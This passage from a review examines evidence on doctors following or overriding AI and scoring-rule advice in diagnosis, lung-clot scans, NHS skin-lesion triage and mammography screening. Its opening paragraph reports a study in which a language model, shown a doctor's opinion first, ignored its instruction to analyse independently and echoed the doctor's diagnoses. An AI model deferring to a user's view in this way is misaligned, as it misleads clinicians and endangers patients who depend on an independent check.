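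The overall difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which include further tests, the group that saw the AI output first scored 8.9 points higher. After physicians in the other group consulted the model, their scores on those items rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

When the model was given the doctor's opinion first, it did not reliably analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, although it had been instructed to do so. In 48% of the sampled cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the model went first, its list included all three diagnoses from a doctor who had worked alone in only 3% of cases. If a doctor types that a patient's chest pain is probably muscular and then asks whether the patient needs more tests, the model may therefore repeat the doctor's opinion.

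Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reviewed 52 studies in clinical settings and also found that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI output together than when they judged the case first. This probably depends on the quality of the tool, because any arrangement that makes clinicians follow advice more closely will raise their accuracy if the advice is usually better than their own judgment and lower it if it is usually worse.

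### Experience

The clearest figures on experience come from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% when the suggestion was right to 20% when it was wrong. It fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

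*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a steeper gradient by experience among nine readers. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the healthy scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI had marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases.

Liu and colleagues also found, across their 52 studies, that less experienced doctors gain more from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Junior doctors seem to follow advice more closely whether it is right or wrong. A hospital that tested a tool only on its specialists would therefore underestimate both its benefits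 and its dangers for junior doctors.

Experience did not matter in every study. It made no significant difference to scores in Everett and colleagues' trial. In Vinas and colleagues' experiment, physicians made the same mistakes as members of the public had made in an earlier version.

### Does a doctor's review make AI less accurate?

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026) that AI working alone will often provide better care than physicians who use AI. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors at a task, they write, doctors who review its output are likely to make the results worse. They expect AI to be ready to do some clinical tasks without doctors by 2030.

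Their main evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. It found that adding AI improved the results when people were better at the task, but adding a person made them worse when the AI was better. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the *JAMA* article also cites the review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors blame algorithm aversion, which they say appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. They add that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it.

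Critics question whether this evidence applies to patients. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that nearly all of it comes from written or simulated cases. Ranji objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that better scores on single tasks do not always mean better health, and cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved doctors' records but not the main outcome for patients. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says in Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". Two of the four *JAMA* authors also have a commercial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

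In some trials, doctors using AI did better than doctors alone. In Everett and colleagues' trial, for example, they scored 82–85% against 75%. Supporters of clinician review can cite these results, but they show only that doctors should consult the AI. Testing whether doctors should be free to overrule it requires comparing doctors using AI with the AI alone. In the same trial, the AI alone scored 87–90%, higher than either group of doctors who used it, though the difference could be due to chance. Both sides can also cite the review by Liu and colleagues, which found that AI usually helped clinicians but that clinicians using AI rarely outperformed the better of the clinician or the AI alone.

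Adding people's diagnoses to those of a stronger model can improve accuracy if the people make different mistakes from the model. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which found that combining diagnoses from people and language models gave the most accurate results because their mistakes differed. Overriding differs from pooling separate opinions because a doctor who has read the advice no longer has a separate opinion.

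The *JAMA* argument is weakest for advice against testing, because a needless test and a missed disease lower accuracy equally. Suppose a tool advises against testing 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have the disease. If doctors reject 70% of the wrong advice and 9% of the right advice, close to the rates for step-by-step reasoning in Spitzer and colleagues' study, they will test 7 of the 10 sick patients and 89 of the 990 healthy ones. These overrides lower the share of correct decisions from 99.0% to 90.8%. But about 7% of the patients tested have the disease, far above the testing threshold of 1.8% used for lung clots. If that threshold applies, the overrides do more good than harm even though they reduce accuracy.

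The argument is stronger where AI is clearly better and both kinds of error matter about equally. Emanuel and his colleagues themselves make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed doctors. Most of the experiments on wrong advice come from radiology.

### What written cases leave out

The 70% in this example comes from a study in which the model was wrong in at least one case in five. Wrong advice was also common in other experiments, affecting three of six cases in the two trials with deliberate ChatGPT errors, 12 of 40 mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study, and 12 of 90 X-rays in Bernstein and colleagues'. By contrast, only about one in 300 patients cleared by CoDE-ACS, the heart-attack score, had a missed heart attack. A doctor could follow such a tool for months without meeting an error, and would probably become less watchful. The mammogram study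 came closest to these conditions because it started with ten correct suggestions, and it produced the largest drop in accuracy of any experiment described here.

Disease was also far more common than in most clinics. Half of Bernstein and colleagues' patients had lung cancer, and the radiologists knew that the researchers had selected the X-rays. They may have been more willing to override a "normal" label than in ordinary practice, where almost every such label is right.

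Clinicians in these experiments could not harm a patient or be sued. *Do as AI say* acknowledges that a web-based study can only partly capture the risk of a decision. Real stakes might make doctors order more tests to be safe, or less willing to go on record contradicting a tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured patient outcomes.

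Clinicians must also answer a written case immediately. In practice, a doctor treating the 58-year-old man with chest pain could repeat his troponin test in three hours, or send him home with instructions to return if the pain comes back. This follow-up gives her a chance to correct a mistake, and she may rely on it when she accepts advice against a scan.

In these experiments, the doctors usually had no more information than the tool. Everett and colleagues note that their written cases supplied the history, examination and test results that a doctor would normally have to gather. Even a sign such as grey, sweating skin has to be described in the text, where a language model can read it too. Meehl expected formulas to outperform doctors under these conditions.

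## Order logs: what scans found when doctors overrode rule-based advice

Hospitals that build a scoring rule into their ordering software can record whether the doctor followed the rule's advice for each scan. Researchers match these records with the scan reports to see what scans ordered against the advice showed. The records cover real decisions by doctors who could examine their patients. Much of this research concerns suspected clots in the lungs.

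### The Wells score and the D-dimer test

Wells, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Excluding Pulmonary Embolism at the Bedside without Diagnostic Imaging*, combined a simple score with the D-dimer blood test so that some emergency patients could avoid a scan. The score runs from 0 to 12.5:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in a leg vein | 3 |
| A lung clot is the most likely diagnosis, or as likely as any other | 3 |
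| Pulse above 100 | 1.5 |
| Recent surgery or several days in bed | 1.5 |
| Previous clot in a leg or lung | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 |
| Cancer | 1 |

In the two-level version used by the alerts described here, a patient with more than 4 points goes straight to CT pulmonary angiography. A patient with 4 or fewer has a D-dimer test first and is scanned only if the result is raised. D-dimer is a fragment produced when the body breaks down a clot. Infection, cancer, surgery and old age also raise it, so a raised result is only weak evidence of a clot.

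The doctor's own suspicion is worth 3 points, the same as a leg-vein clot. A woman with chest pain and a pulse of 110 scores 1.5 if her doctor thinks a muscle strain is more likely than a clot, and 4.5 if he thinks a clot is more likely. A doctor who adds points for his suspicion and then overrides the advice because of that suspicion counts it twice.

A later pathway called YEARS handles borderline D-dimer results differently. As NEJM Journal Watch describes it, YEARS keeps three of the Wells items: signs of a leg clot, coughing up blood, and a lung clot as the most likely diagnosis. Patients with none of them can skip the scan if their D-dimer is below 1,000 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL), and everyone else needs a result below 500. A patient with a result of 700 therefore needs a scan only if at least one of the three items is present.

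### The Boston study

Zihao Yan and colleagues studied an ordering alert at a Boston emergency department with about 60,000 visits a year. When a doctor ordered a lung scan, the software calculated the Wells score and, if it was 4 or less, suggested a D-dimer test. In Radiology Business' *When providers follow CDS guidelines, the odds of an acute PE finding*, the researchers describe the alert as "education-only", meaning doctors could ignore it and go ahead with the scan.

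Between January 2011 and August 2013, doctors ordered 2,993 scans and overrode the alert for 589 of them, about one in five. The scans found a clot in 4.2% of the overrides and 11.2% of the rest. After adjustment for patients' risk factors, the odds of finding a clot were 51.3% lower when doctors overrode the alert. HealthDay's *Adherence to clinical decision support ups odds of acute PE ID* (2017) notes that one of the researchers had financial ties to Medicalis, a maker of imaging-order software, and had licensed a patent to it.

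The 589 overrides combine two different decisions:

| What the doctor did | Scans | Clots found | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the pathway | 2,404 | 270 | 11.2% |
| Skipped the D-dimer in a patient with a low score | 563 | 25 | 4.4% |
| Scanned a patient with a low score and a normal D-dimer | 26 | 0 | 0% |

For the 563 patients, the software had recommended a blood test first, which is cheaper than a scan. Only the other 26 scans went against advice that the patient needed no more tests. None of them showed a clot, but with so few scans, the true rate could still be as high as 13%. The study is therefore mostly about doctors who skipped a blood test, and it provides little evidence about doctors who disbelieved a normal result.

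### What the blood test would have saved

The doctors would probably have found most of the 25 clots even if they had followed the alert. A patient with a clot usually has a raised D-dimer, which would have led to the same scan.

Crichlow, Cuker and Mills (2012), in *Overuse of computed tomography pulmonary angiography in the evaluation of patients*, studied how often skipping a D-dimer test led to an avoidable lung scan. They followed 152 emergency patients who had a scan. Of these, 72 had a low Wells score and no D-dimer test, so the researchers tested stored blood samples. The result was normal in 16 of the 72 (22%). Another five patients had a low score and a normal result on a D-dimer test their own doctors had ordered. None of these 21 patients had a clot on the scan or in the next 90 days.

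If 22% of Yan's 563 patients would also have had a normal blood test result, the test would have prevented about 125 scans. The 22% comes from only 72 people, so the number of scans prevented could be from about 80 to 190. The remaining 440 or so scans would have found all or nearly all of the 25 clots.

Other evidence supports the assumption that few clots would have been missed. The Hospitalist summarises a study of 627 emergency patients who all had a risk score, a D-dimer test and a scan, so their doctors' choices could not distort the results. Of these patients, 4.5% had clots, about the same rate as among Yan's overrides. Every patient at low or intermediate risk who had a clot had a raised D-dimer.

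Skipping the D-dimer blood test also explains only a small part of the difference between 4.2% and 11.2%. Without the 125 unnecessary scans, the yield among the 563 patients would have been about 5.7% instead of 4.4%. Yan and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared only patients with low scores, so doctors were probably skipping the D-dimer in patients who were already at lower risk.

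### Scans after a normal D-dimer

Several other hospitals have counted the clots that doctors found after a normal D-dimer. The results range from none to one in seven, largely because the hospitals tested different kinds of patients.

For *Assessment of the Utilization of Validated Diagnostic Predictive Tools and D-Dimer* (2023), a study at a public hospital in New York, Kharawala, Seo and colleagues had two reviewers independently calculate each patient's Wells score without knowing the scan result. This makes the study the closest match to Yan's 26 patients. Three of the five clots found in such patients were subsegmental, meaning they were in the smallest arteries visible on the scan.

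*Utilization of serum D-dimer assays prior to computed tomography pulmonary angiography scans* (Salehi, Phalpher and colleagues, 2021) covers three emergency and urgent care sites in Ontario. Nine patients had a total of ten positive scans after a normal D-dimer. A blood specialist recommended starting or changing treatment for seven of them, all of whom had clots larger than subsegmental. Four of those seven had previously had a lung clot. The researchers had no reliable Wells scores, so some of these patients may have been at too high a risk for a normal D-dimer to rule out a clot.

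This problem is more obvious in a Birmingham audit, *Evaluating Age-Adjusted D-dimer and Clinical Decision-Making in Suspected Pulmonary Embolism* (Basheer, Jerry and colleagues, 2026). Clots were nearly as common after a normal D-dimer (14.0%) as among all patients with a D-dimer result (16.5%), giving a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, as weak as a borderline result. But the average Wells score was above 4 even among patients without a clot, so many of them should have gone straight to a scan. Doctors may also have scanned patients with normal results only when something else worried them. Basheer and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a test of the pathway.

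The table includes two more studies. In *Comparing 'clinical hunch' against clinical decision support systems*, Medson, Yu and colleagues (2022) reviewed 1,566 emergency patients at a teaching hospital. *Impact of a Clinical Decision Support System on Computed Tomographic Pulmonary Angiogram* (2024) covers inpatients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts.

| Study | Wells score | Scans after a normal D-dimer | Clots found | Larger than subsegmental, or needing treatment |
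|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Low | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Kharawala and colleagues | Low | 122 | 5 | 2 |
| Mass General Brigham inpatients | Any | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Medson and colleagues | Any | 94 | 3 | 0 |
| Salehi and colleagues | Any | 343 | 10 | 7 |
| Basheer and colleagues | Any | 164 | 23 | Not reported |

Some of these scans were not deliberate overrides. In Medson and colleagues' study, doctors ordered 55 of the 94 scans after the D-dimer result was available. They ordered the other 39 at about the same time as the blood test, so in many of those cases they probably did not wait for the result.

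### Why the gap differs between hospitals

Doctors' overrides had a lower yield in each of these four studies, but the difference was much smaller in some than in others:

| Study | Patients | Yield when doctors followed the advice | Yield when they overrode it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goehler and colleagues | Emergency | 11.2% | 2.6% |
| Yan and colleagues | Emergency | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Medson and colleagues, Wells score | Emergency | 19% | 11% |
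| Mass General Brigham | Inpatients | 18.3% | 14.2% |

Part of the reason is that "overriding" means different things across the studies. Health Imaging's *Researchers test the impact of CDS on ordering CTA pulmonary embolism studies* describes the pilot by Alexander Goehler and colleagues, which covered 853 scans in 2015. Their algorithm combined several risk scores and could recommend no further testing. The 2.6% is the yield in patients who were scanned despite that advice, whereas most overrides in the other studies were scans done without a D-dimer test.

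The score and the D-dimer blood test are less useful for hospital inpatients than for emergency patients. Many inpatients have cancer, have had surgery or have spent days in bed, so clots are more common and the D-dimer is often raised even in patients without a clot. A doctor who expects a raised result has little reason to wait for it. At Mass General Brigham, doctors overrode the alert for 1,064 of 2,429 scans, or 44%. Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces use of CT for pulmonary embolism* reports that the researchers suspect doctors avoid the test because they consider it not specific enough for inpatients.

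Patients with high Wells scores, who are more likely to have a clot, also raise the yield in the group whose doctors followed the pathway. In Medson and colleagues' study, the yield was 21% in patients with high scores, 14% in patients with low scores and a raised D-dimer, and 11% in patients with low scores and a normal or missing D-dimer. Limiting the comparison to low scorers therefore narrows the gap from 19% against 11% to 14% against 11%.

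In the Ontario study, scans found a clot in 11.3% of patients scanned without a D-dimer test and 9.9% of those scanned after one, a difference that could be due to chance. But the group without a D-dimer probably included some high-risk patients who did not need the test.

Medson and colleagues conclude that clinicians should trust the rules over a "clinical hunch". They counted a scan as a hunch if the patient's notes mentioned no rule and the doctor ordered no D-dimer. These 786 scans had a yield of 15%, compared with 18–26% for scans that fitted one of four rules. But the hospital had no alert, and the researchers calculated the scores afterwards from the notes, only 5% of which mentioned any rule. A scan of a patient with a high Wells score and no D-dimer could count both as a hunch and as recommended by the Wells pathway, so the comparison does not separate judgment from rules.

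### Which overrides the testing threshold would justify

At the 1.8% testing threshold for lung clots, scans would find a clot in about 1.6% of patients. The yield was far higher when doctors overrode the advice for inpatients (14.2%) or bypassed a rule in Medson and colleagues' study (6–13%). A hospital that blocked all of these scans without offering another test would probably do more harm than good.

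Yan's 563 scans were also above the threshold, but that shows only that the patients needed some kind of test. Their doctors were choosing between an immediate scan and a D-dimer blood test that might lead to a scan later. An immediate scan finds extra clots only in patients whose D-dimer would have been normal, and Crichlow and colleagues found none in 21 such patients. Being above the threshold is therefore no reason to skip the D-dimer. Skipping it makes more sense if the result is almost certain to be raised, or if the patient is too ill to wait.

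Scans after a normal D-dimer are harder to judge. Excluding Birmingham, where many patients had high scores, the studies in the earlier table found 18 clots in 645 scans (2.8%). Only nine of those clots (1.4% of scans) were larger than subsegmental or led to a change in treatment. These patients were probably at higher risk than others with a normal result, because a doctor had decided to scan them anyway. For an ordinary patient with a low score and a normal D-dimer, a scan is probably not worthwhile. The Ontario cases suggest that a previous lung clot is a better reason to override the advice than general unease.

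In Goehler and colleagues' pilot, the 2.6% yield works out to about eight clots in 300 scans. The true rate could be from about 1% to 5%, so the yield of these overrides may have been above or below the threshold. The 2.6% is also an average across doctors who differed widely in how often they followed the algorithm, from 15% to 68% of scans among those who ordered at least ten.

### Scores that doctors enter themselves

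The software bases its advice only on what the doctor enters. In *Examining clinical decision support integrity* (2014), Gupta, Raja and colleagues compared the D-dimer results that doctors had entered for 1,296 emergency patients with the laboratory's values. Doctors had entered 90.7% correctly. In 55 orders (4.2%), a wrong entry prevented an alert from appearing. The researchers found no missed clots, but they suspect that some doctors made these wrong entries on purpose.

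An order like this looks as if the doctor followed the advice. If the patient was at low risk, the order lowers the yield in the group counted as following the advice and makes the gap between following and overriding look smaller than it is.

The 3 points for suspecting a clot cause more trouble because no laboratory test can check them. Medson and colleagues calculated the Wells score in two ways. When they gave every patient the 3 points, 404 of the 1,566 scans bypassed the pathway. When they gave the points only to patients whose notes listed a clot as a possible diagnosis or mentioned a rule, 826 did. A hospital could therefore appear to halve its override rate just by changing how it scores this item. AuntMinnie's *Why are doctors overriding CT guidelines for PE patients?* reports a similar problem in another study, where 25% or 37.3% of scans went against the Wells criteria, depending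 on the scoring method.

### Clots too small to matter

A positive scan does not always mean the patient benefited. Subsegmental clots made up 21% of the clots in Medson and colleagues' study and 8.8% of those in *RESPECT-ED*, which covered 7,077 scans from 15 Australasian emergency departments. Kharawala and colleagues cite expert reviews in which nearly 30% of supposed subsegmental clots were indeterminate and up to 15% were false alarms, mostly because the patient's breathing had blurred the image.

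Even a real subsegmental clot may not need treatment. Blood thinners carry a risk of serious bleeding, which Medson and colleagues put at 7%. According to ACEP Now, American chest physicians' guidelines suggest monitoring some patients with these clots instead of treating them. If treatment brings little benefit, the testing threshold is higher than 1.8%.

Yan and colleagues did not count subsegmental or indeterminate findings, so their 25 clots were probably more important than 25 clots in a study that counted such findings. For the same reason, the 26 scans after a normal D-dimer may have shown small clots that the researchers did not count.

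### Patients who never had a scan

A log of scans leaves out every patient whose doctor decided not to order one. If a doctor follows an alert and sends home a patient who has a clot, the log omits the case. For the same reason, the log cannot show whether doctors overrode the alert for the right patients.

Comparing scans with all visits gives some idea of what happened to the rest. Mass General Brigham introduced an alert in its emergency departments in June 2022. Rosovsky, Isabelle and colleagues (2024), in *CT Pulmonary Angiogram Clinical Pretest Probability Tool*, compared the year before with the year after:

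| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 455,038 | 476,639 |
| Scans | 14,825 (3.26% of visits) | 13,276 (2.79% of visits) |
| Scans that found a clot | 1,371 | 1,184 |
| Yield | 9.25% | 8.92% |
| Positive scans per 1,000 visits | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The scan rate fell by 14.5%, but the share of scans that found a clot hardly changed. If the alert had removed only needless scans, that share should have risen to about 10.8%. Instead, doctors found about 250 fewer clots than they would have at the previous year's rate per visit.

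This does not prove that they missed 250 clots. Covid-19 makes clots more likely, and the first year included the Delta wave and the first Omicron wave. Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces volume of CT pulmonary angiogram requests* quotes the researchers' warning that Covid may have affected the results. The hospitals had introduced the alert because of a worldwide shortage of the dye these scans require, which gave doctors another reason to order fewer. The study measured scan use and yield but did not count patients who went home with an undiagnosed clot.

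Among the group's inpatients, scans fell by 7.4%, from 17.5 to 16.2 per 1,000 admissions, but positive scans stayed at about 2.7 per 1,000. This would be expected if doctors had mainly given up needless scans. However, the researchers identified only four cancelled orders, so most of the fall must have come from scans that doctors never ordered, whether because of the alert, the dye shortage or something else.

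Results elsewhere have been less encouraging. *Mandatory assignment of modified Wells score before CT angiography for pulmonary embolism* describes an emergency department that made doctors enter a score before ordering the scan. The requirement improved neither the use of scans nor the share of scans that found a clot.

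## Image-reading tools in routine use: what second readers caught

Some services that use image classifiers have fuller records than the logs of lung scans, because a specialist looks at every image the tool clears. Two of the largest are the NHS hospital service that uses DERM to sort suspicious skin lesions and a German breast-screening programme in which software tags mammograms as "normal".

### How DERM clears a skin lesion

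In England, GPs send patients with a suspicious mole or patch of skin to an urgent cancer pathway, but only about 6% of them have skin cancer. DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, is meant to take some of the others off the pathway before a hospital dermatologist sees them.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes how DERM works. A photographer or healthcare assistant photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. DERM then assigns the lesion to one of seven classes: three cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma), three precancerous or very early conditions, and "benign". It reports the most serious class whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if a harmless growth is more likely,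 so it tends to send unclear lesions to a dermatologist.

The developers set the thresholds to catch at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas but only 90% of basal cell carcinomas, which are usually less dangerous.

A patient is "eligible for discharge" if DERM has labelled every one of their lesions benign. Discharged patients leave the urgent cancer pathway without seeing a hospital dermatologist, and get a letter with the result and advice to come back if the lesion changes. DERM cannot assess lesions that are under a nail, on a palm or sole, hidden by hair or tattoos, or too large for the lens. These go straight to a dermatologist.

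In the second read, a consultant dermatologist under contract to Skin Analytics checks each proposed discharge within 48 hours. She sees the patient's medical history as well as the photographs, whereas DERM analyses only the magnified image. If she overrides the discharge, a hospital dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides whether the patient needs an appointment or a biopsy, or can be discharged after all.

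### One cancer for every 108 overrides

NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* summarises an evaluation that Unity Insights and the University of Surrey carried out for the government. It covered 9,649 patients at four NHS sites between February 2022 and April 2023. Second readers overturned 754 (36%) of the proposed discharges. Hospital dermatologists discharged 307 of those patients (41%) anyway. Seven of the 754 had cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinoma.

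That is about 108 overrides for each cancer found. The 754 overrides were 36% of roughly 2,090 proposed discharges, so the second readers checked about 300 discharges per cancer. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on new technology, gives prices in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). The company charges £17 for a second read, and a remote review by hospital staff costs £8.20. At those prices, each cancer cost about £6,000 to find, not counting appointments and biopsies for the 440 or so patients who stayed on the pathway and did not have cancer.

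A yield of 0.9% is below the 1.8% testing threshold for lung clots, but reviewing a photograph has none of the harms of a CT scan. Second readers may also find precancerous lesions, which are not included in the count of seven. In Birmingham, 1,430 lesions that DERM labelled benign had a final diagnosis, and Thomas and colleagues report that 97 of them were precancerous or similar.

Their paper covers hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk and compares two versions of the software:

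| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed discharges | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Overrides by second readers | 583 (37%) | 734 (41%) |
| Overridden patients whom hospital dermatologists discharged anyway | 206 | 270 |
| Cancers found through overrides | 12 | 0 |

Second readers overrode the newer version slightly more often, although it made fewer serious mistakes. The study found no cancers in 734 overrides, but the true rate could be as high as 0.5%, and some patients were still awaiting a final diagnosis. Second readers in the NHS evaluation, which probably involved mostly the newer version, did find cancers.

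Thomas and colleagues conclude that hospitals can safely drop the second read for low-risk lesions. All six authors were Skin Analytics employees or advisers.

### What the follow-up could have missed

These counts leave out any cancer that both DERM and the second reader missed. In the NHS evaluation, about 1,340 patients were discharged after both had cleared them. The evaluators looked for patients who returned within six months and found no evidence of a wrong discharge. In *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, an independent assessment for NICE, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody did further tests on patients whom a dermatologist had discharged.

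Six months is a short time for a slow-growing tumour. Thomas and colleagues describe four lesions from an earlier period in Birmingham that doctors diagnosed as cancer only when the patient came to the pathway a second time. Only one of the four patients returned within six months. DERM had not cleared any of these lesions, but they show how long a patient with a missed cancer can take to return. Other patients with a missed cancer may go to a different hospital.

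If the 1,340 patients really were free of cancer, the second readers chose well which cases to override. If they had picked 36% of the cases at random and found seven cancers, about 12 more would have been expected among the rest. This comparison is weak because follow-up lasted only six months.

Walton and colleagues used company data from Birmingham and London to estimate how DERM would perform alone. It would discharge 52% of the lesions it assessed, and about one in 65 of those discharges would be wrong, or 0.8% of all lesions. The second readers found only one cancer in 300. Part of the gap comes from what each group counted. Walton and colleagues included Bowen's disease, a very early cancer confined to the skin's surface layer. They also counted lesions instead of patients, so their figure includes missed cancers in patients who would still see a dermatologist about another suspicious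 lesion. Melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas accounted for only about a quarter of the wrong discharges.

### NICE's decision and the dermatologists' objections

On 1 May 2025 NICE recommended DERM for three years on condition that the company collects more evidence. Hospitals can use it with or without a second read, but they have to monitor its accuracy, and a healthcare professional must review the results of patients with black or brown skin.

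The extra review reflects a lack of data. In Thomas and colleagues' study, only 94 lesions on the two darkest of six skin types had a final diagnosis. DERM correctly referred the one basal cell carcinoma and two early or precancerous lesions among them, but three cases are too few to show how often it would miss a cancer. DERM also cannot be used on palms, soles or nails, where melanoma most often develops in people with darker skin.

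For patients in general, NICE's *Committee discussion* cites an estimate that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. If 6% of patients have cancer, that would mean finding roughly two more cancers per 1,000 patients. The committee was unsure how second reads would affect dermatologists' workload.

NICE's first draft asked for more research before hospitals used DERM. After formal challenges, a panel ruled that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* now advises hospitals to start with a second read and drop it "once there is local confidence in implementation practices", except for patients with black or brown skin. It gives no number of cases or miss rate that would justify that confidence. West Middlesex University Hospital began discharging patients without a dermatologist's input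 in July 2025, according to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust. Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (October 2026) announced autonomous use across South East England.

The British Association of Dermatologists had objected to this kind of use in a December 2022 letter, which appears with the company's answers in Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022). The association argued that studies had overestimated the accuracy of AI because they did not reflect the full range of skin disease, and that such tools could miss rare but serious cancers. It said that a consultant still needed to confirm that a lesion was benign, and that ordinary teledermatology, in which a dermatologist reviews photographs remotely, would have sorted these patients correctly the first time. It also believed that the law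 required a consultant's team to see every urgent referral.

Skin Analytics replied that DERM had caught all 161 cancers in recent Birmingham data and all 62 in West Suffolk. The company wrote that the tool did not need to recognise 2,000 skin conditions because it only had to separate possible cancers from benign lesions. The company also said it knew of no law against autonomous use and had introduced the second read mainly to reassure hospitals.

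The worry about rare cancers had some basis. The older version of DERM labelled three of 16 rare cancers as benign, though two of those three were melanoma deposits beneath normal-looking skin, which a review panel judged unsuitable for the service. The newer version flagged all three rare cancers it assessed. It is still unclear how DERM compares with teledermatology, and NICE has asked the company for better evidence. In one study that NICE considered, DERM caught 94% of cancers and teledermatology 97%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the two cleared similar shares of the other lesions.

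### The "normal" tag in German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the mammogram with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, where they decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

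For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the radiologists used software from the company Vara, which employed three of the authors. The software tagged 59% of these women's scans as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. Another 1.5% triggered a "safety net", which displayed an alert and marked the area of concern if the radiologist had first read the scan unaided and seen nothing suspicious. The software gave no assessment of the remaining scans.

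Radiologists still read the scans with a "normal" tag, and their overrides and responses to the safety net had very different yields:

| | Scans tagged "normal" | Safety-net alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Scans tagged, or alerts shown | 154,891 | 2,233 |
| Sent to a consensus conference, or alert accepted | 8,032 | 1,077 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |
| Recalls per cancer | 95 | 3 |

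The software therefore caught about ten times as many cancers missed by a radiologist as radiologists caught in scans it had tagged as normal. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers it caught would otherwise have gone undetected, but the other radiologist might have spotted some of them. Sixty-one of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form that may never become dangerous. Radiologists also rejected more than half of the software's alerts, and the researchers need two to three years of follow-up to learn how often those rejections were right.

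Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans for which the software gave no opinion. The average was 39 seconds for tagged scans and 67 seconds for all untagged scans. Tagged scans are easier to read, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so the tag itself may not have made radiologists faster.

The "normal" tag may have made some radiologists less watchful, as false "normal" labels did in laboratory experiments. The software also rated the control group's scans but kept the results hidden. Among the 107,164 control scans it rated normal, radiologists found 25 cancers, or 23 per 100,000. When at least one radiologist could see the tag, they found 20 cancers, or 13 per 100,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36.

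This gap is close to what chance could produce, and scans were not randomly assigned to the groups. Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each scan, and some preferred to open tagged scans in the AI viewer. The normal-rated scans they read without it may have been less typical. Still, the 20 cancers may understate what fully attentive readers would have found.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group, compared with 2.5% lower in the actual AI group. Skipping the tagged scans would have spared about five women per 1,000 a recall. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% above the control group's rate instead of 17.6%, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read.

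### Mammograms without a human reading

The Spanish AITIC trial, published by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested a strategy of this kind on 31,301 women. The software classified low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to the abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer, every mammogram also had a standard double reading in parallel, so no woman depended on the software alone and the researchers could see which cancers it would have missed.

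The AI strategy and standard reading together found 252 cancers. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 54 were found only by the AI strategy and 24 only by standard reading. The software had rated 11 of those 24 as low risk. Most of the 11 were subtle, and nine were in women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional mammogram. Since the AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%, the software must have cleared roughly 20,000 mammograms, or about 1,800 for each cancer it missed.

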